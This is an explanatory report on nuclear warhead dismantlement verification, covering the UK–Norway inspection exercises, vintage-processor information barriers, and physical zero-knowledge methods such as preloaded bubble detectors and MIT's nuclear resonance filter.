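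The inspectors could not watch the most sensitive steps. *Semiannual Technical Summary* (Mykkeltveit, 2012) includes photographs of the Norwegian hosts lifting the bomb from its container and removing a hatch to reveal the mock core, both out of the inspectors' sight. Before dismantlement began, the inspectors searched the rooms with radiation detectors and sealed possible exits. After each stage, the hosts presented a new sealed container holding the part that was supposed to contain the core, and the information barrier tested it. Ordinary detectors then checked that the other containers held nothing radioactive. The barrier gave a green light all four times.

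The hosts supplied the seals, so the inspectors needed a way to tell whether anyone had swapped one. They glued glitter to each seal and photographed the random pattern. Later they took a second photograph and switched rapidly between the two images on a screen, which made any difference easy to see. This worked well, but some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors found it almost impossible to seal the vehicles satisfactorily. They also could not seal the dismantlement tools, which were in use, and the covers over the tools could have hidden a shielded container for removing material.

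The hosts made mistakes of their own. At times inspectors outnumbered hosts in the room, and some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised. The hosts also realised that several answers, each harmless alone, might together reveal a secret. They suggested that a host agree to requests only "in principle" until it had seen all of them.

Both teams finished with high confidence that they had met their obligations. The inspectors reported an unbroken chain of custody from the first container to the last. But Norway and the United Kingdom acknowledged that nothing in the exercise could show that the object had been an Odin bomb to begin with. They concluded that a state without nuclear weapons could help maintain the chain of custody, but they could not say what it might contribute to solving this initialisation problem. The teams also skipped the most contentious step by assuming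 that the equipment had already passed certification and authentication.

### Why the 2010 inspectors could not form a strategy

The Norwegian sites had little security, so the partners held a third exercise at an AWE site in December 2010. The British now played Torland and the Norwegians played Luvania, with a team that included people who had inspected chemical weapons sites or civilian nuclear material. The Norwegians had to visit the building where a bomb would arrive for inspection and work out how they would later monitor its dismantlement.

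The planners deliberately made the encounter difficult. They told the hosts to put security first, to behave as if they had never dealt with inspectors, and to respond to requests without volunteering anything. The inspectors arrived expecting a full briefing and plans of the buildings. In a separate account of the exercise, Norway and the United Kingdom report what the hosts held back.

| What the inspectors wanted | Why the hosts held it back | What the inspectors could not judge |
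|---|---|---|
| Maps and building plans | The layout was part of the site's physical security | Where somebody might remove material unseen |
| The container's construction | The container was part of the weapon's physical protection | Whether the seals and the radiation detector would work on it |
| Transport routes and timetables | Weapons are vulnerable in transit | How this building fitted into the whole process |
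| Background radiation readings | They might reveal what went on in the building | Whether the host could fake a measurement |

Each refusal had a sensible reason, but together they left the inspectors without the facts they needed to plan. To decide where to put a radiation detector, they had to know how much radiation the container would absorb and what else in the building might affect the reading. To decide where to put seals, they had to know how the container opened and which exits somebody could use. The information barrier could not supply these facts, because it protects secrets inside the measurement, and inspectors need to know about the surroundings to interpret it.

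Safety rules on explosives and radiation made matters worse, because the hosts could allow only four inspectors into the building at a time, for no more than 75 minutes. These limits also made the visit easier for the hosts to control. The inspectors thought "the facility" meant the room that held the container, but the hosts meant the whole building, so changing into protective clothing used up much of the time the inspectors had expected to spend with the container.

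The two sides tried random selection with a batch of seals that the hosts offered. The inspectors chose one set to take away for destructive testing and another to use on the container. The hosts carried the second set a short distance in a clear bag so that the inspectors could watch it, but both sides lost sight of the bag at some points on the way.

The inspectors completed the visit but had little confidence in what they had learned. The partners concluded that inspections are more successful when the host cooperates. The comparison with 2009 supports this only weakly, because the planners had changed the hosts' behaviour, the level of security, the site and the teams' roles all at once. The exercise is better evidence that inspectors can fail to get enough information even when the host breaks no rules. Norwegian participants told Plant that the exercise was a turning point, because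 they saw that the security problems their British colleagues had described were real.

In response to the failure, the partners recommended that both sides hold several preparatory visits and agree on procedures before inspectors arrive. They also suggested that a host ask why each fact is secret. A warhead's design has to stay secret, but the host might share some details of a building's security under a reciprocal agreement and then change its guards or locks to compensate.

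### Trust and confidence

The exercises left the partners unsure what inspectors meant when they reported "high confidence". Researchers at King's College London, who worked with the partners on this question, defined confidence as a judgement based on evidence and trust as a belief that the other party has good intentions. Norway might trust Britain to dismantle a warhead and yet have no way to tell if Britain did not. Two rivals might distrust each other completely and still be confident that they would detect cheating. The partners concluded that verification has to produce high confidence whatever the level of trust.

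They also warned that people can mistake trust for confidence. In 2009 the hosts and inspectors became friendlier as the work went on, and the inspectors called the hosts' cooperation exemplary. Some of the inspectors' high confidence may have been trust in the hosts, since they had not authenticated the machine whose green lights they relied on.

From 2013 the partners and King's College London studied this through exercises in Norway, in which students from universities in Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, Britain and the United States played hosts and inspectors. The researchers controlled the technical information the players received and the human factors that might affect trust, and observed how these changed the players' assessment of the inspection. They collected data through questionnaires, interviews, group discussions and comments made during play. They had run six exercises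 by April 2015, when they were still analysing the data and planned to publish the results. Reistad, in *Disarmament Verification*, counts eight exercises by late 2016.

In the partners' own exercises, inspectors grew more confident when they could isolate the object and keep control of it, when they understood the site's routine, and when the hosts tried to help. Vague or inconsistent information made them less confident. Understanding the routine was useful because an inspector who knows what normally happens at a site is more likely to notice a change.

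### The partners' verdict

Norway and the United Kingdom describe the machine as "a research tool" and say it would be hard to use in real inspections for several reasons. A site may not allow the equipment into a sensitive area or allow enough time to set it up. The engineers also found that they could not design authentication separately from the inspection procedures, because how somebody might tamper with a machine depends on who stores, moves and operates it.

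They still believed that joint design can help both parties trust a machine. They thought the parties should agree in writing on what data the machine collects, how it analyses them and how all its hardware and software works. The agreement should also cover the machine's whole life, including the host's safety and security rules. Norway and Britain are military allies, however, and their reported tests used laboratory samples, not warhead parts. The project showed that engineers from a nuclear-armed and a non-nuclear state can design such a machine without sharing weapon information, but not whether Britain would certify it for use on a real warhead or whether a suspicious inspector would accept its answer.

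Other governments were cautious too. In December 2011 the partners held a workshop in London for 12 non-nuclear states and the United States. The delegates widely accepted that equipment both sides could trust would need major technical development.

Plant, who had helped to present the barrier to other governments, is more critical. He thinks the early work was valuable mainly because a nuclear-armed and a non-nuclear state were doing it together, and that Britain achieved much more in its less publicised work with the United States. He estimates that Britain spent £2–3 million a year on arms-control verification research. Its nuclear weapons programme had a budget of over £40 billion for ten years, so the research received less than a thousandth as much. In his view, Britain had put more effort into disarmament diplomacy than into technical progress.

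### After the Initiative

The barrier project ended in 2016 with the publication of its designs. Members of the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification used it to discuss technical problems, but according to Plant it did not become central to later research.

Britain and Norway continued to cooperate in the Quad, a group with Sweden and the United States that began in 2015, according to Chambers (2020), of the British Foreign Office. In October 2017 the four countries held a two-week exercise called LETTERPRESS at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons base in England. They used the cases and containers of a retired British bomb and followed realistic handling procedures. This time they practised monitoring the withdrawal of warheads from military service, which a treaty might require long before dismantlement. One senior Swedish participant told Plant that they had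 never learned as much in a fortnight.

By 2019 the Quad had not published a detailed report on LETTERPRESS of the kind Britain and Norway had published on their exercises. Its stated aim had also become less ambitious. In 2016 it promised a "model verification protocol", a set of procedures that negotiators could adapt for a treaty, but by 2018 it offered only "model verification strategies". Plant suspects that Britain and the United States were more comfortable with the weaker wording. The Quad tested inspector-supplied equipment at the Y-12 plant in 2022.

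## Making the electronics simple enough to inspect

British and Norwegian engineers published their machine's circuits and code, but the program ran on a commercial chip whose internal design is not public. An inspector could read all the code without knowing exactly how the chip would execute it. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton proposed using a 1970s processor simple enough that people have mapped all of its transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip.

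### The case for old hardware

Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, set a standard that they say no information barrier has met in thirty years of research. The host must accept measurements on classified objects, and the inspector must have high confidence in the answer, which might require access to the machine afterwards. Their argument for old hardware has three premises:

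1. The deadlock persists because neither party can trust the electronics. Modern chips are too complex for anybody to show that they contain no hidden switch or side channel.
2. People can inspect a 1970s processor completely. It also has so little computing power that a hidden program would be very hard to fit in.
3. The processor's makers could not have planted a fault aimed at warhead inspections, because nobody had imagined that use. It is also implausible that a suitable flaw has gone unnoticed for over forty years.

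Kütt and Glaser chose the MOS 6502, which ran early home computers and arcade machines. It has 4,237 transistors, while processors from the early 1990s have millions and current ones have billions. The original design documents are not available, but one enthusiast project worked out the complete circuit from high-resolution photographs of the chip, and another used that circuit to build a copy from separate transistors. Kütt and Glaser believe there may be no better-understood microprocessor.

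The electronics are only part of the deadlock. A transparent chip cannot show that the reference warhead is genuine or stop somebody from swapping the machine overnight. But it might change who supplies the machine. According to the manual for TRIS, Sandia's template system, the host must provide the equipment because protecting classified information comes first. Kütt and Glaser (2017), in *Vintage Verification*, suggest that inspectors could bring their own barrier, since such a limited computer would have little capacity to secretly collect and leak data.

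### Processors in earlier barriers

Most designers of information barriers have called for simplicity, but Kütt and Glaser found that few achieved it. They compared the processors:

| System | Processor | Clock speed | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET | Intel 186 and an FPGA | 6–25 MHz | Custom |
| AMS/IB | Intel 386SX and 486DX | 25 and 66 MHz | ROM-DOS, Windows |
| Next Generation system | x86 for measurement, 8051 for the barrier | 12 MHz (8051) | Windows XP, custom |
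| TRIS | 586 | Not given | ROM-DOS |
| TRIS, second version | AMD 586 and an FPGA | 133 MHz | ROM-DOS |
| UK–Norway | ATmega 2560 | 16 MHz | Custom |
| Princeton, first prototype (IBX) | Xilinx Zynq-7010 | 866 MHz | Linux |
| Princeton, second prototype (IBX II) | MOS 6502 | 1 MHz | Apple IIe's built-in software |

An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. The AMD 586 has about four million transistors, nearly a thousand times as many as the 6502. The UK–Norway chip is much simpler than the AMD 586, but its design is closed and its built-in permanent memory could retain secret data. The table omits the Third Generation system because, according to Kütt and Glaser, nobody built a prototype.

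*Designing Minimum-Functionality Attribute Measurement Hardware*, a Los Alamos paper by Karpius and Williams, attributes this complexity to developers having concentrated on automating the measurement and protecting the host's secrets, while mostly treating authentication as an afterthought.

### The first Princeton prototype

The Princeton group's own first machine had the same weakness. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (Kütt, Göttsche and Glaser, 2016) describes the Information Barrier Experimental (IBX), which compared templates using a sodium iodide detector and a small commercial computer called the Red Pitaya. The parts cost about $700. The group wanted a cheap common platform on which outside experts could look for vulnerabilities, not a machine for real inspections.

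The IBX recorded a cobalt-60 source as its template. It then made 50 one-minute measurements of the same source and 50 with a weak caesium-137 source nearby, which added about 7 per cent to the count. For each measurement, it added up the new spectrum and the template from low energy to high and found the largest gap between the two running totals. The average gap was 0.004 for the cobalt alone and 0.016 with the caesium nearby, each with a spread of 0.003, and the group set the threshold at 0.010. If the spread is one standard deviation, the threshold is two standard deviations from either average, so a longer series would probably include some errors.

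Anyone could read the software, but the Red Pitaya's processor and circuit board were proprietary, even though its maker had advertised "open instruments for everyone". The module that supplied high voltage to the detector was also proprietary. The group called the board an interim solution.

### How the Apple IIe prototype works

For the second machine, IBX II, Kütt and Glaser used an Apple IIe from the early 1980s. It has eight slots for extra circuit boards, and they designed two boards for it. One supplies high voltage to a sodium iodide detector. The other converts each electrical pulse from the detector into a number representing the gamma ray's energy. The designs are public, and Princeton Engineering puts the cost at about $250.

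The 6502 sorts the pulses into 256 energy channels. Reading one pulse takes about 50 microseconds, during which the machine cannot record another. At 2,000 gamma rays per second, the rate Kütt and Glaser expect one metre from an inspected object, about 9.5 per cent of the counts overlap with another pulse. The machine stops after 262,144 counts, which takes a little over two minutes at that rate.

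Welding rods containing thorium surround the detector and produce a known peak at 2,614 keV. The program finds this peak, corrects the energy scale and merges the channels into 12 broad bins. The code fits into about 4,000 bytes and needs less than 1,500 bytes of additional memory to run.

The program then compares the bins with the template:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

where Mᵢ is the new count in bin i and Tᵢ is the template's count. Random variation in a count is roughly its square root, so dividing by Tᵢ shows how large the squared difference is compared with chance. Here is the calculation for two objects, using three invented bins:

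| Bin | Template | Object A | A's contribution | Object B | B's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 930 | 1 | 840 | 4 |
| 2 | 400 | 380 | 1 | 400 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 90 | 1 | 160 | 36 |
| Total | 1,400 | 1,400 | 3 | 1,400 | 40 |

Object A's score of 3 is ordinary random variation, but object B's score of 40 is far too high to be random variation. B has 60 fewer counts than the template in the first bin and 60 more in the third, and the change in the smaller bin adds nine times as much to the score.

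The machine always stops at the same total count, so it compares the shape of the spectrum rather than the strength of the radiation. It would distinguish a weaker object with the same spectrum only because the thorium rods would supply a larger share of the counts.

### What the trials tested

Kütt and Glaser again used cobalt-60 as the valid object, and added a weak caesium-137 source to make the invalid one. They measured each 150 times. The scores fell into two clearly separate groups, on either side of a threshold they had arbitrarily set at 100.

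That threshold leaves a wide margin for valid objects. With 12 bins and a fixed total, chance alone should produce a score of about 11. In their paper on punched-card templates, Glaser and colleagues used a threshold of 30 and calculated that a valid object would exceed it by chance about once in 1,000 measurements.

Real warheads of the same type also differ from each other, which is harder to allow for. With 262,144 counts, a 2 per cent difference in every bin takes the score above 100. TRIS allows more variation in some energy groups than in others, but the Apple's simple sum does not, so it might reject a genuine warhead. Kütt and Glaser expect the parties to negotiate the threshold and adjust the bins and their weights.

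The tests with laboratory sources show that the old Apple computer can detect a small difference between two simple spectra, but those sources do not reproduce plutonium's overlapping peaks, its absorption of its own radiation, or the effect of a container. Glaser and colleagues also report 100 measurements of a solid 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball in August 2017, all with scores well below 30. But they measured the same ball each time, so the results don't measure differences between warheads. They scaled the data down to the Apple's total and cite the earlier IBX when describing the equipment, so the Apple may not have taken the readings.

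The prototype could leak data because it can save complete spectra to a floppy disk. This was useful for the trials but would be unacceptable to a host. In a conference abstract also called *Vintage Verification*, Glaser and Kutt (2018) describe a demonstration mode that displays the spectrum and the score, and an inspection mode that shows only a red or green light. A machine for real inspections would have to leave out the disk routine and the demonstration mode.

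### Hiding a new circuit in an old chip

Designers in the 1970s could not have planned to deceive a warhead inspector, but someone could make a counterfeit 6502 today. An anonymous commenter on the electronics website Hackaday (2018) suggested, without giving evidence, that a modern processor and memory could fit inside an old chip design and escape notice in an X-ray. The sizes involved make this plausible. Glaser and Kutt say that the 6502's manufacturing process is about 600 times coarser than a 14-nanometre one. By simple scaling, the area of one old transistor would hold over 300,000 modern ones, many more than the whole 6502 contains.

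The chip's type does not prove its age either, because production has never stopped. The five examples that Kütt and Glaser showed in 2017 date from 1978 to 2012. They suggested several ways to establish that a particular chip is genuine, and argued that only one of them has to work:

- **X-ray microscopy.** Inspectors could compare an image of the chip with the known layout without destroying it. But an image that clearly shows the old transistors might miss much smaller ones beside them. To rule out a modern addition, the microscope would have to resolve modern parts, which Kowitt and colleagues say X-ray imaging cannot do.
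- **Proof of age.** If a forensic test showed that a chip dated from 1982, nobody could have hidden a 14-nanometre circuit in it when it was made. Inspectors would have to date the silicon as well as the package, because a forger could put new silicon into an old package.
- **Proof of origin.** The parties could trace a chip to a source that neither controlled. One of the group's chips came from a 1982 arcade machine. They would still have to guard it from then on.
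- **Logic testing.** Engineers could feed signals into the chip and compare its responses with a simulation of the 6502. This would expose a crude copy, but not a hidden circuit that stays inactive until it receives a secret signal.

In 2019 Kütt and Glaser still described checking the chip as future work. Proof of age looks like the most promising of these methods because nobody has to see every transistor.

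The electronics are also cheap, so the parties can afford to build more copies and take more of them apart, which makes random selection more practical.

### Parts that are not old

Even a genuine 6502 depends on newer parts. Kütt and Glaser used a commercial module for the high-voltage supply, mainly for safety, and say they could easily replace it with separate components. The converter is a more serious problem because it handles the detector's signal before the processor does. A hidden switch there could send false numbers to the 6502, which would then report that a dummy matched the template even though its own calculation was correct.

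The program is also new, so the chip's age is no evidence that the program can be trusted. It is short enough for a specialist to read in full, but even short programs can hide malicious behavior. The Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, was about an imaginary information barrier in 2015. Brotz, in his paper on trusting treaty equipment, says visual inspection may be enough for simpler parts but not for programmable ones.

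Kütt and Glaser were considering punched cards to replace the electronic memory that stores the program. Inspectors could see the holes and compare the cards with an agreed set before each visit. They could then confirm that nobody had changed the program, but not that the agreed version was harmless. The 4,000-byte program would fill about 63 cards at 512 bits per card, the size Glaser and colleagues chose for their template.

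A simple machine may become more complicated as developers add features. Glaser told Princeton Engineering that earlier designs had gained "a bell and a whistle here or there" until nobody fully understood them. In 2017 the developers still wanted to subtract background radiation, correct for detector drift and perhaps add a case to block radio signals. Their 2019 paper does not list background subtraction among the program's functions. An Apple IIe also has a keyboard, a video output and other features that an inspection does not need. Kütt and Glaser therefore suggest a single-purpose computer for a possible field version, with only the processor, memory and a few other parts.

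### Alternatives proposed since 2020

Another option is a modern chip with a public design. Minnich (2020) argues for this approach in *Hardware That Is Less Untrusted*, saying that users of CATALINK, a proposed communication system, must be able to trust it down to the transistors. A public design would avoid the main drawback of the Red Pitaya and the UK–Norway processor. Inspectors could use the design to see what a chip should contain, but they would still have to check that a particular chip follows it, and the chip's parts would be much smaller than the 6502's.

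Sandia has chosen flexibility over minimal hardware. *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2023) describes a barrier built around an FPGA, a chip that engineers could reprogram to work with many kinds of detector. The parties would then not need new certification and authentication procedures for each instrument. An earlier Sandia presentation with British co-authors, *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* (Brotz, Hymel and colleagues, 2016), places FPGAs between custom chips and general-purpose processors in both cost and unneeded functions. But somebody could also reprogram the chip to cheat, so inspectors would have to check its configuration every time.

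Kowitt and colleagues say that vintage computers "ease but do not eliminate" the problem, because they still run stored programs that inspectors have to authenticate. The team's analogue barrier has no program. It sends bursts of neutrons through the object and sorts them by arrival time, which depends on their energy. After each burst, the voltage on a capacitor rises at a steady rate and so acts as a clock. One circuit starts counting neutrons when the voltage reaches a set level, and another stops the count at a higher level.

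In the trial, the team counted neutrons in two time windows. Uranium-235 absorbs many of the neutrons that arrive between 54 and 58 microseconds, while neither uranium-235 nor uranium-238 strongly absorbs those that arrive between 95 and 105 microseconds. The ratio of the two counting rates was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of about six standard deviations. The team used flat plates and has not yet tested plutonium or more realistic shapes. Changing the time windows requires physically adjusting the circuit, whereas a programmable machine needs only new software.

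Inspectors could also test the complete system instead of examining each chip. *Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adapts a software technique in which testers try many unusual inputs and look for unexpected differences in the responses, and demonstrates it on a sodium iodide detector. Such a test covers the detector and converter as well as the processor, so it could expose tampering that examining the 6502 alone would miss. It would still miss a hidden switch that the host turned on only for the real measurement. A 2024 version of the paper calls authentication an open problem.

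By 2022 Glaser was also looking for methods that need no trusted electronics. In *Keeping Secrets at a Distance* (2022), he says that 25 years of research had not produced the technologies needed to verify future agreements, and he describes a way to check remotely that nothing in a storage room has moved. During a single visit, inspectors send radio signals into the room and privately record how it reflects them. Later they repeat some of the signals from a distance, and the reflections change if an object has moved by about three millimetres. The host cannot record all the correct reflections in advance because there are about 10²² possible signals. The method does not measure what is inside a container, so inspectors would still need another way to confirm that the stored objects were warheads.

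## Keeping the secret out of the machine: physical zero-knowledge methods

A conventional information barrier records secret information about a warhead and then has to keep it from leaking. In 2012 Glaser, the computer scientist Boaz Barak and the physicist Robert Goldston proposed a measurement that would never record the secrets. The inspector could look at all the data, so neither party would have to trust a sealed computer. The idea comes from zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography, which convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

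### Three requirements for a proof

A proof usually shows why a statement is true. Proving that 91 is not prime by writing 7 × 13, for example, also reveals its factors. In the 1980s the cryptographers Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal only that the statement is true. The checker poses random challenges, and someone making a false claim is very unlikely to keep meeting them by luck.

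Such proofs suit digital records, and *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) uses them to track declared warheads without disclosing operational data. Checking the warhead itself takes a physical version, which has to meet three requirements:

- **Completeness:** if the host presents a valid object, the inspector will very probably accept it.
- **Soundness:** if the host presents an invalid object, the inspector will very probably reject it, whatever the host does to deceive them.
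- **Zero knowledge:** the inspector learns only that the statement is true.

*Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015) defines the third requirement exactly. A proof is perfectly zero-knowledge if what the inspector observes has the same probability distribution for every value of the secret that makes the statement true. The inspector could then have produced equally good data with a random number generator, without inspecting anything. Because real objects always differ slightly, the paper also defines a statistical version, in which the distributions only have to be indistinguishable.

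By this definition, a green light from an information barrier is also a zero-knowledge proof, provided that both parties can trust the barrier. A zero-knowledge proof protects the host's secrets only if the host follows the procedure and its statement is true, and it protects the inspector from a false pass only if the inspector follows the procedure.

### Marbles and counters

Glaser and colleagues explain their method with marbles. Alice, the host, wants to show Bob, the inspector, that her two bags contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. In advance, she prepares ten pairs of buckets, choosing a large random number for each pair and pouring that many marbles into both of its buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and checks that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts the totals. If each bag holds 30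 marbles and each of those buckets held 5,712, he finds 5,742 in both.

If the bags held 30 and 25 marbles, Alice could cheat by putting five extra marbles in one bucket. With one rigged pair, she goes undetected only if Bob leaves that pair unexamined, which has a probability of 1/10. If she rigs two pairs, he is certain to open at least one of them. Repeating the procedure with new buckets reduces her chance of going undetected to 1/100.

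Bob does learn that neither bag holds more than 5,742 marbles. Alice can make this leak as small as she likes by using larger random numbers, and a counter that returns to zero removes it. Glaser and colleagues imagined a neutron detector with such a counter. In their example, 137,531 neutrons reach the detector. The random variation in that count is about 371, its square root, so the smallest digits are noise, while the largest might reveal something about the design. The counter keeps only three binary digits from the middle, so it advances one step for every 512 neutrons and goes back to 0 after 7. The 137,531 neutrons move it 268 steps, which is 33 full turns plus 4 steps.

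Before the measurement, the host secretly sets the counter to a random starting value, in this case 5. The final reading is

(5 + 4) mod 8 = 1

where "mod 8" means the remainder after dividing by 8. The inspector sees the 1 but cannot work out the 4. A start of 1 and a signal of 0 would give the same reading, as would a start of 2 and a signal of 7, and all eight starting values are equally likely. Two detectors with the same secret start can still show whether two objects match:

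| Object | Secret start | Signal | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference warhead | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Matching object | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Different object | 5 | 6 | 3 |

A dummy would pass only if its neutron count at every detector either matched exactly or differed by exactly 4,096, which would bring the counter back to the same reading. Glaser and colleagues simulated arrays of 22 by 22 detectors and a simplified plutonium pit. The comparison revealed when 800 grams of plutonium had been removed and when the metal had been replaced with oxide or with lead. But the detector was hypothetical, and counters with secret starting values would probably need electronics that both parties could trust.

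### The photographic negative

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) describes a version that uses detectors that already existed. A bubble detector is a glass tube of gel containing thousands of tiny droplets of liquid above its boiling point. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in the gel, so a second exposure adds to the first. The detector has no electronics to tamper with.

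The method works like placing a photograph over its own negative:

1. The parties agree on a number called N_max. This is how many bubbles each detector should contain after exposure to the neutron source with nothing in the way.
2. In private, the host measures how many neutrons pass through a warhead to each detector position. It then exposes each new detector until it contains the number of bubbles needed to make up the difference. These "preloads" form a negative of the warhead's image.
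3. At the inspection, the host presents at least two sets of preloaded detectors, which it says are identical. The inspector randomly chooses which set to use with the reference warhead and which with the object under inspection.
4. The neutron source irradiates both objects, each with its own set of detectors behind it. Each party measures the source's output with its own instrument.
5. The parties count the bubbles. If the object matches, every detector contains about N_max bubbles, as if nothing had been in front of it. If it does not, part of an image remains.

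The Princeton group's 2014 simulations used an N_max of 5,000; the other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the reference warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 1,800 bubbles in one detector. The host preloads that detector with 3,200 bubbles, so a matching warhead brings the total to 5,000. A dummy that lets through enough neutrons to make 2,100 bubbles brings the total to 5,300, which is more than four standard deviations too high.

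Random variation could also reveal the secret. If the host could place exactly 3,200 bubbles in the detector every time, only the other 1,800 would vary, with a standard deviation of about 42. An inspector who saw many totals could calculate the 1,800 from that spread. The host therefore creates the preload with neutrons, so that its bubble count varies too. The standard deviation of the total is then about 71, the square root of 5,000, whatever the warhead lets through.

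### How confidence grows

A cheating host could make one negative for the real reference warhead and another for the dummy. If the inspector happens to pair each object with its own negative, both results are flat and the cheating succeeds. If the inspector pairs them the other way round, both show an image. Each round therefore has a one-in-two chance of exposing the host, and after r rounds with new preloads the chance is

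1 − 1/2^r

This is 50 per cent after one round, 75 per cent after two and 96.9 per cent after five. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) rounds the last figure to 95 per cent.

The 2015 paper on protocols gives a 50 per cent probability that the objects are identical after one successful round. That is a mistake, because 50 per cent is the chance of catching a cheating host in one round. The probability that the objects match also depends on how suspicious the inspector was beforehand. An inspector who initially thought there was a 10 per cent chance of cheating should lower that estimate to about 5 per cent after one successful round and 0.3 per cent after five.

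Inspecting many objects at once reduces the need for repetition. The same paper considers 25 objects, one reference and 26 negatives. If one object is fake, the inspector catches the host unless the fake gets its own negative, so the chance of detection is 25/26, or 96 per cent. A host that replaces all 25 objects gains 25 warheads for the same risk, because it escapes if the one genuine negative goes to the reference. If it replaces 13, it escapes only about once in 10.4 million attempts, because all 13 fake negatives have to go to fakes.

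These figures apply only if the measurement always detects a mismatch. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) also considers measurements that sometimes miss one. With ten items and a 10 per cent chance of missing a mismatch, a cheating host escapes detection 19 per cent of the time. The host has a 10 per cent chance of a lucky assignment, and the measurement misses the mismatch in 10 per cent of the remaining cases. The paper suggests that the resulting 81 per cent chance of detection may be enough to deter cheating, and the inspector can raise it by repeating the test.

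### The Princeton experiment

Philippe and colleagues tested the negative at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, using five-centimetre cubes of aluminium and steel instead of a warhead. They hid the cubes under an aluminium hood, as a container would hide a real object. A generator fired 14-megaelectronvolt neutrons through the cubes at a row of seven bubble detectors. Each exposure lasted about four minutes, and the team added up ten exposures for each arrangement to reach an N_max of 1,191.

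They then calculated how far the seven totals departed from N_max. A valid object should score about 7 on average. The P value is the chance that a valid object would score at least as high as the one they measured:

| Object | Score | P value |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 6.60 | 0.474 |
| Pattern reversed from left to right | 453.35 | Below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | 132.72 | Below 10⁻¹⁶ |
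| One steel cube removed | 87.80 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.88 | 0.013 |

The last change shows the trade-off in choosing a threshold. If the parties reject any object with a P value below 0.05, they detect the change but also reject one valid object in 20. With a threshold of 0.01, they miss the change. The team recommends a stricter criterion or repeated tests for differences this small.

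The experiment showed that a preload and a matching object produce a flat result with the expected amount of noise. It used no nuclear material and only one viewing angle and one neutron energy. The detectors always carried the negative of the reference, so the team did not test the inspector's random choice. The evidence for detecting changes in weapon materials still came from calculations. For example, Glaser and Goldston simulated replacing tungsten rings with lead and changing the proportion of plutonium-239 in a solid ball from 93.7 to 81.2 per cent.

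### MIT's secret filter

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hide the reading by using a foil whose composition only the host knows. Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues (2016) proposed this method in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*. It uses nuclear resonance fluorescence, in which the nuclei of each isotope absorb X-rays at particular energies and then emit X-rays of their own. The inspector sends an X-ray beam through the warhead, which absorbs some of the rays at those energies. The rest hit the foil, which contains the same isotopes. The fewer rays that reach the foil at an isotope's energy, the fewer it emits toward the detector.

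Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference warhead lets through 40 per cent of the rays at one energy, and that the foil would send 1,000 rays to the detector if nothing blocked the beam. The detector counts 400. It would also count 400 if the warhead let through 80 per cent and the foil were half as effective, so the inspector cannot tell from the count how much the warhead let through. A second warhead of the same type, measured with the same foil, should also give 400.

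The team simulated a Soviet warhead based on the 1989 Black Sea measurements and found that two 21-second measurements could expose a standard set of hoaxes. Danagoulian's slides on the method report that replacing weapons-grade plutonium with uranium-238 changed the strongest signal by 107 standard deviations. Replacing it with fuel-grade plutonium, which is much more similar, changed the signal by 14.6. Kemp called the method "the first unspoofable warhead verification system", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*, which was a large claim for a method tested only in simulation. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) reported laboratory tests a year later.

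The group then turned to slow neutrons, which nuclei also absorb at characteristic energies. *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* (Hecla and Danagoulian, 2018) simulates measurements of a hollow sphere and estimates that such measurements could take less than a second with established neutron sources. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) shows experimentally that the method can compare two objects' isotopes and, by rotating the objects, their shapes.

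MIT's neutron method is not strictly zero-knowledge because, as Engel and Danagoulian acknowledge, the inspector can work out the combined mass and isotopic mix of the object and the filter. If the two together contain ten kilograms of an isotope, the object contains no more than ten. They argue that a filter with one or two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium would make these upper limits too loose for the inspector to learn anything new. The inspector also has to be sure that the host uses the same filter for both measurements. Otherwise, the host could present a dummy and change the filter to compensate.

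### What a failed match reveals

In a successful Princeton inspection, the warhead's image and its negative cancel out, but if something prevents this, part of the negative remains visible. Researchers at Sandia, joined by MacArthur of Los Alamos, examined the method in a one-day exercise in September 2014. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a paper on the results by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, describes the extreme case, in which the neutron source never switches on. The detector in the earlier example would then still contain its 3,200 preloaded bubbles. An inspector who knows that N_max is 5,000 could subtract 3,200 from it to get the secret number, 1,800. Doing the same for every detector would reveal the whole image.

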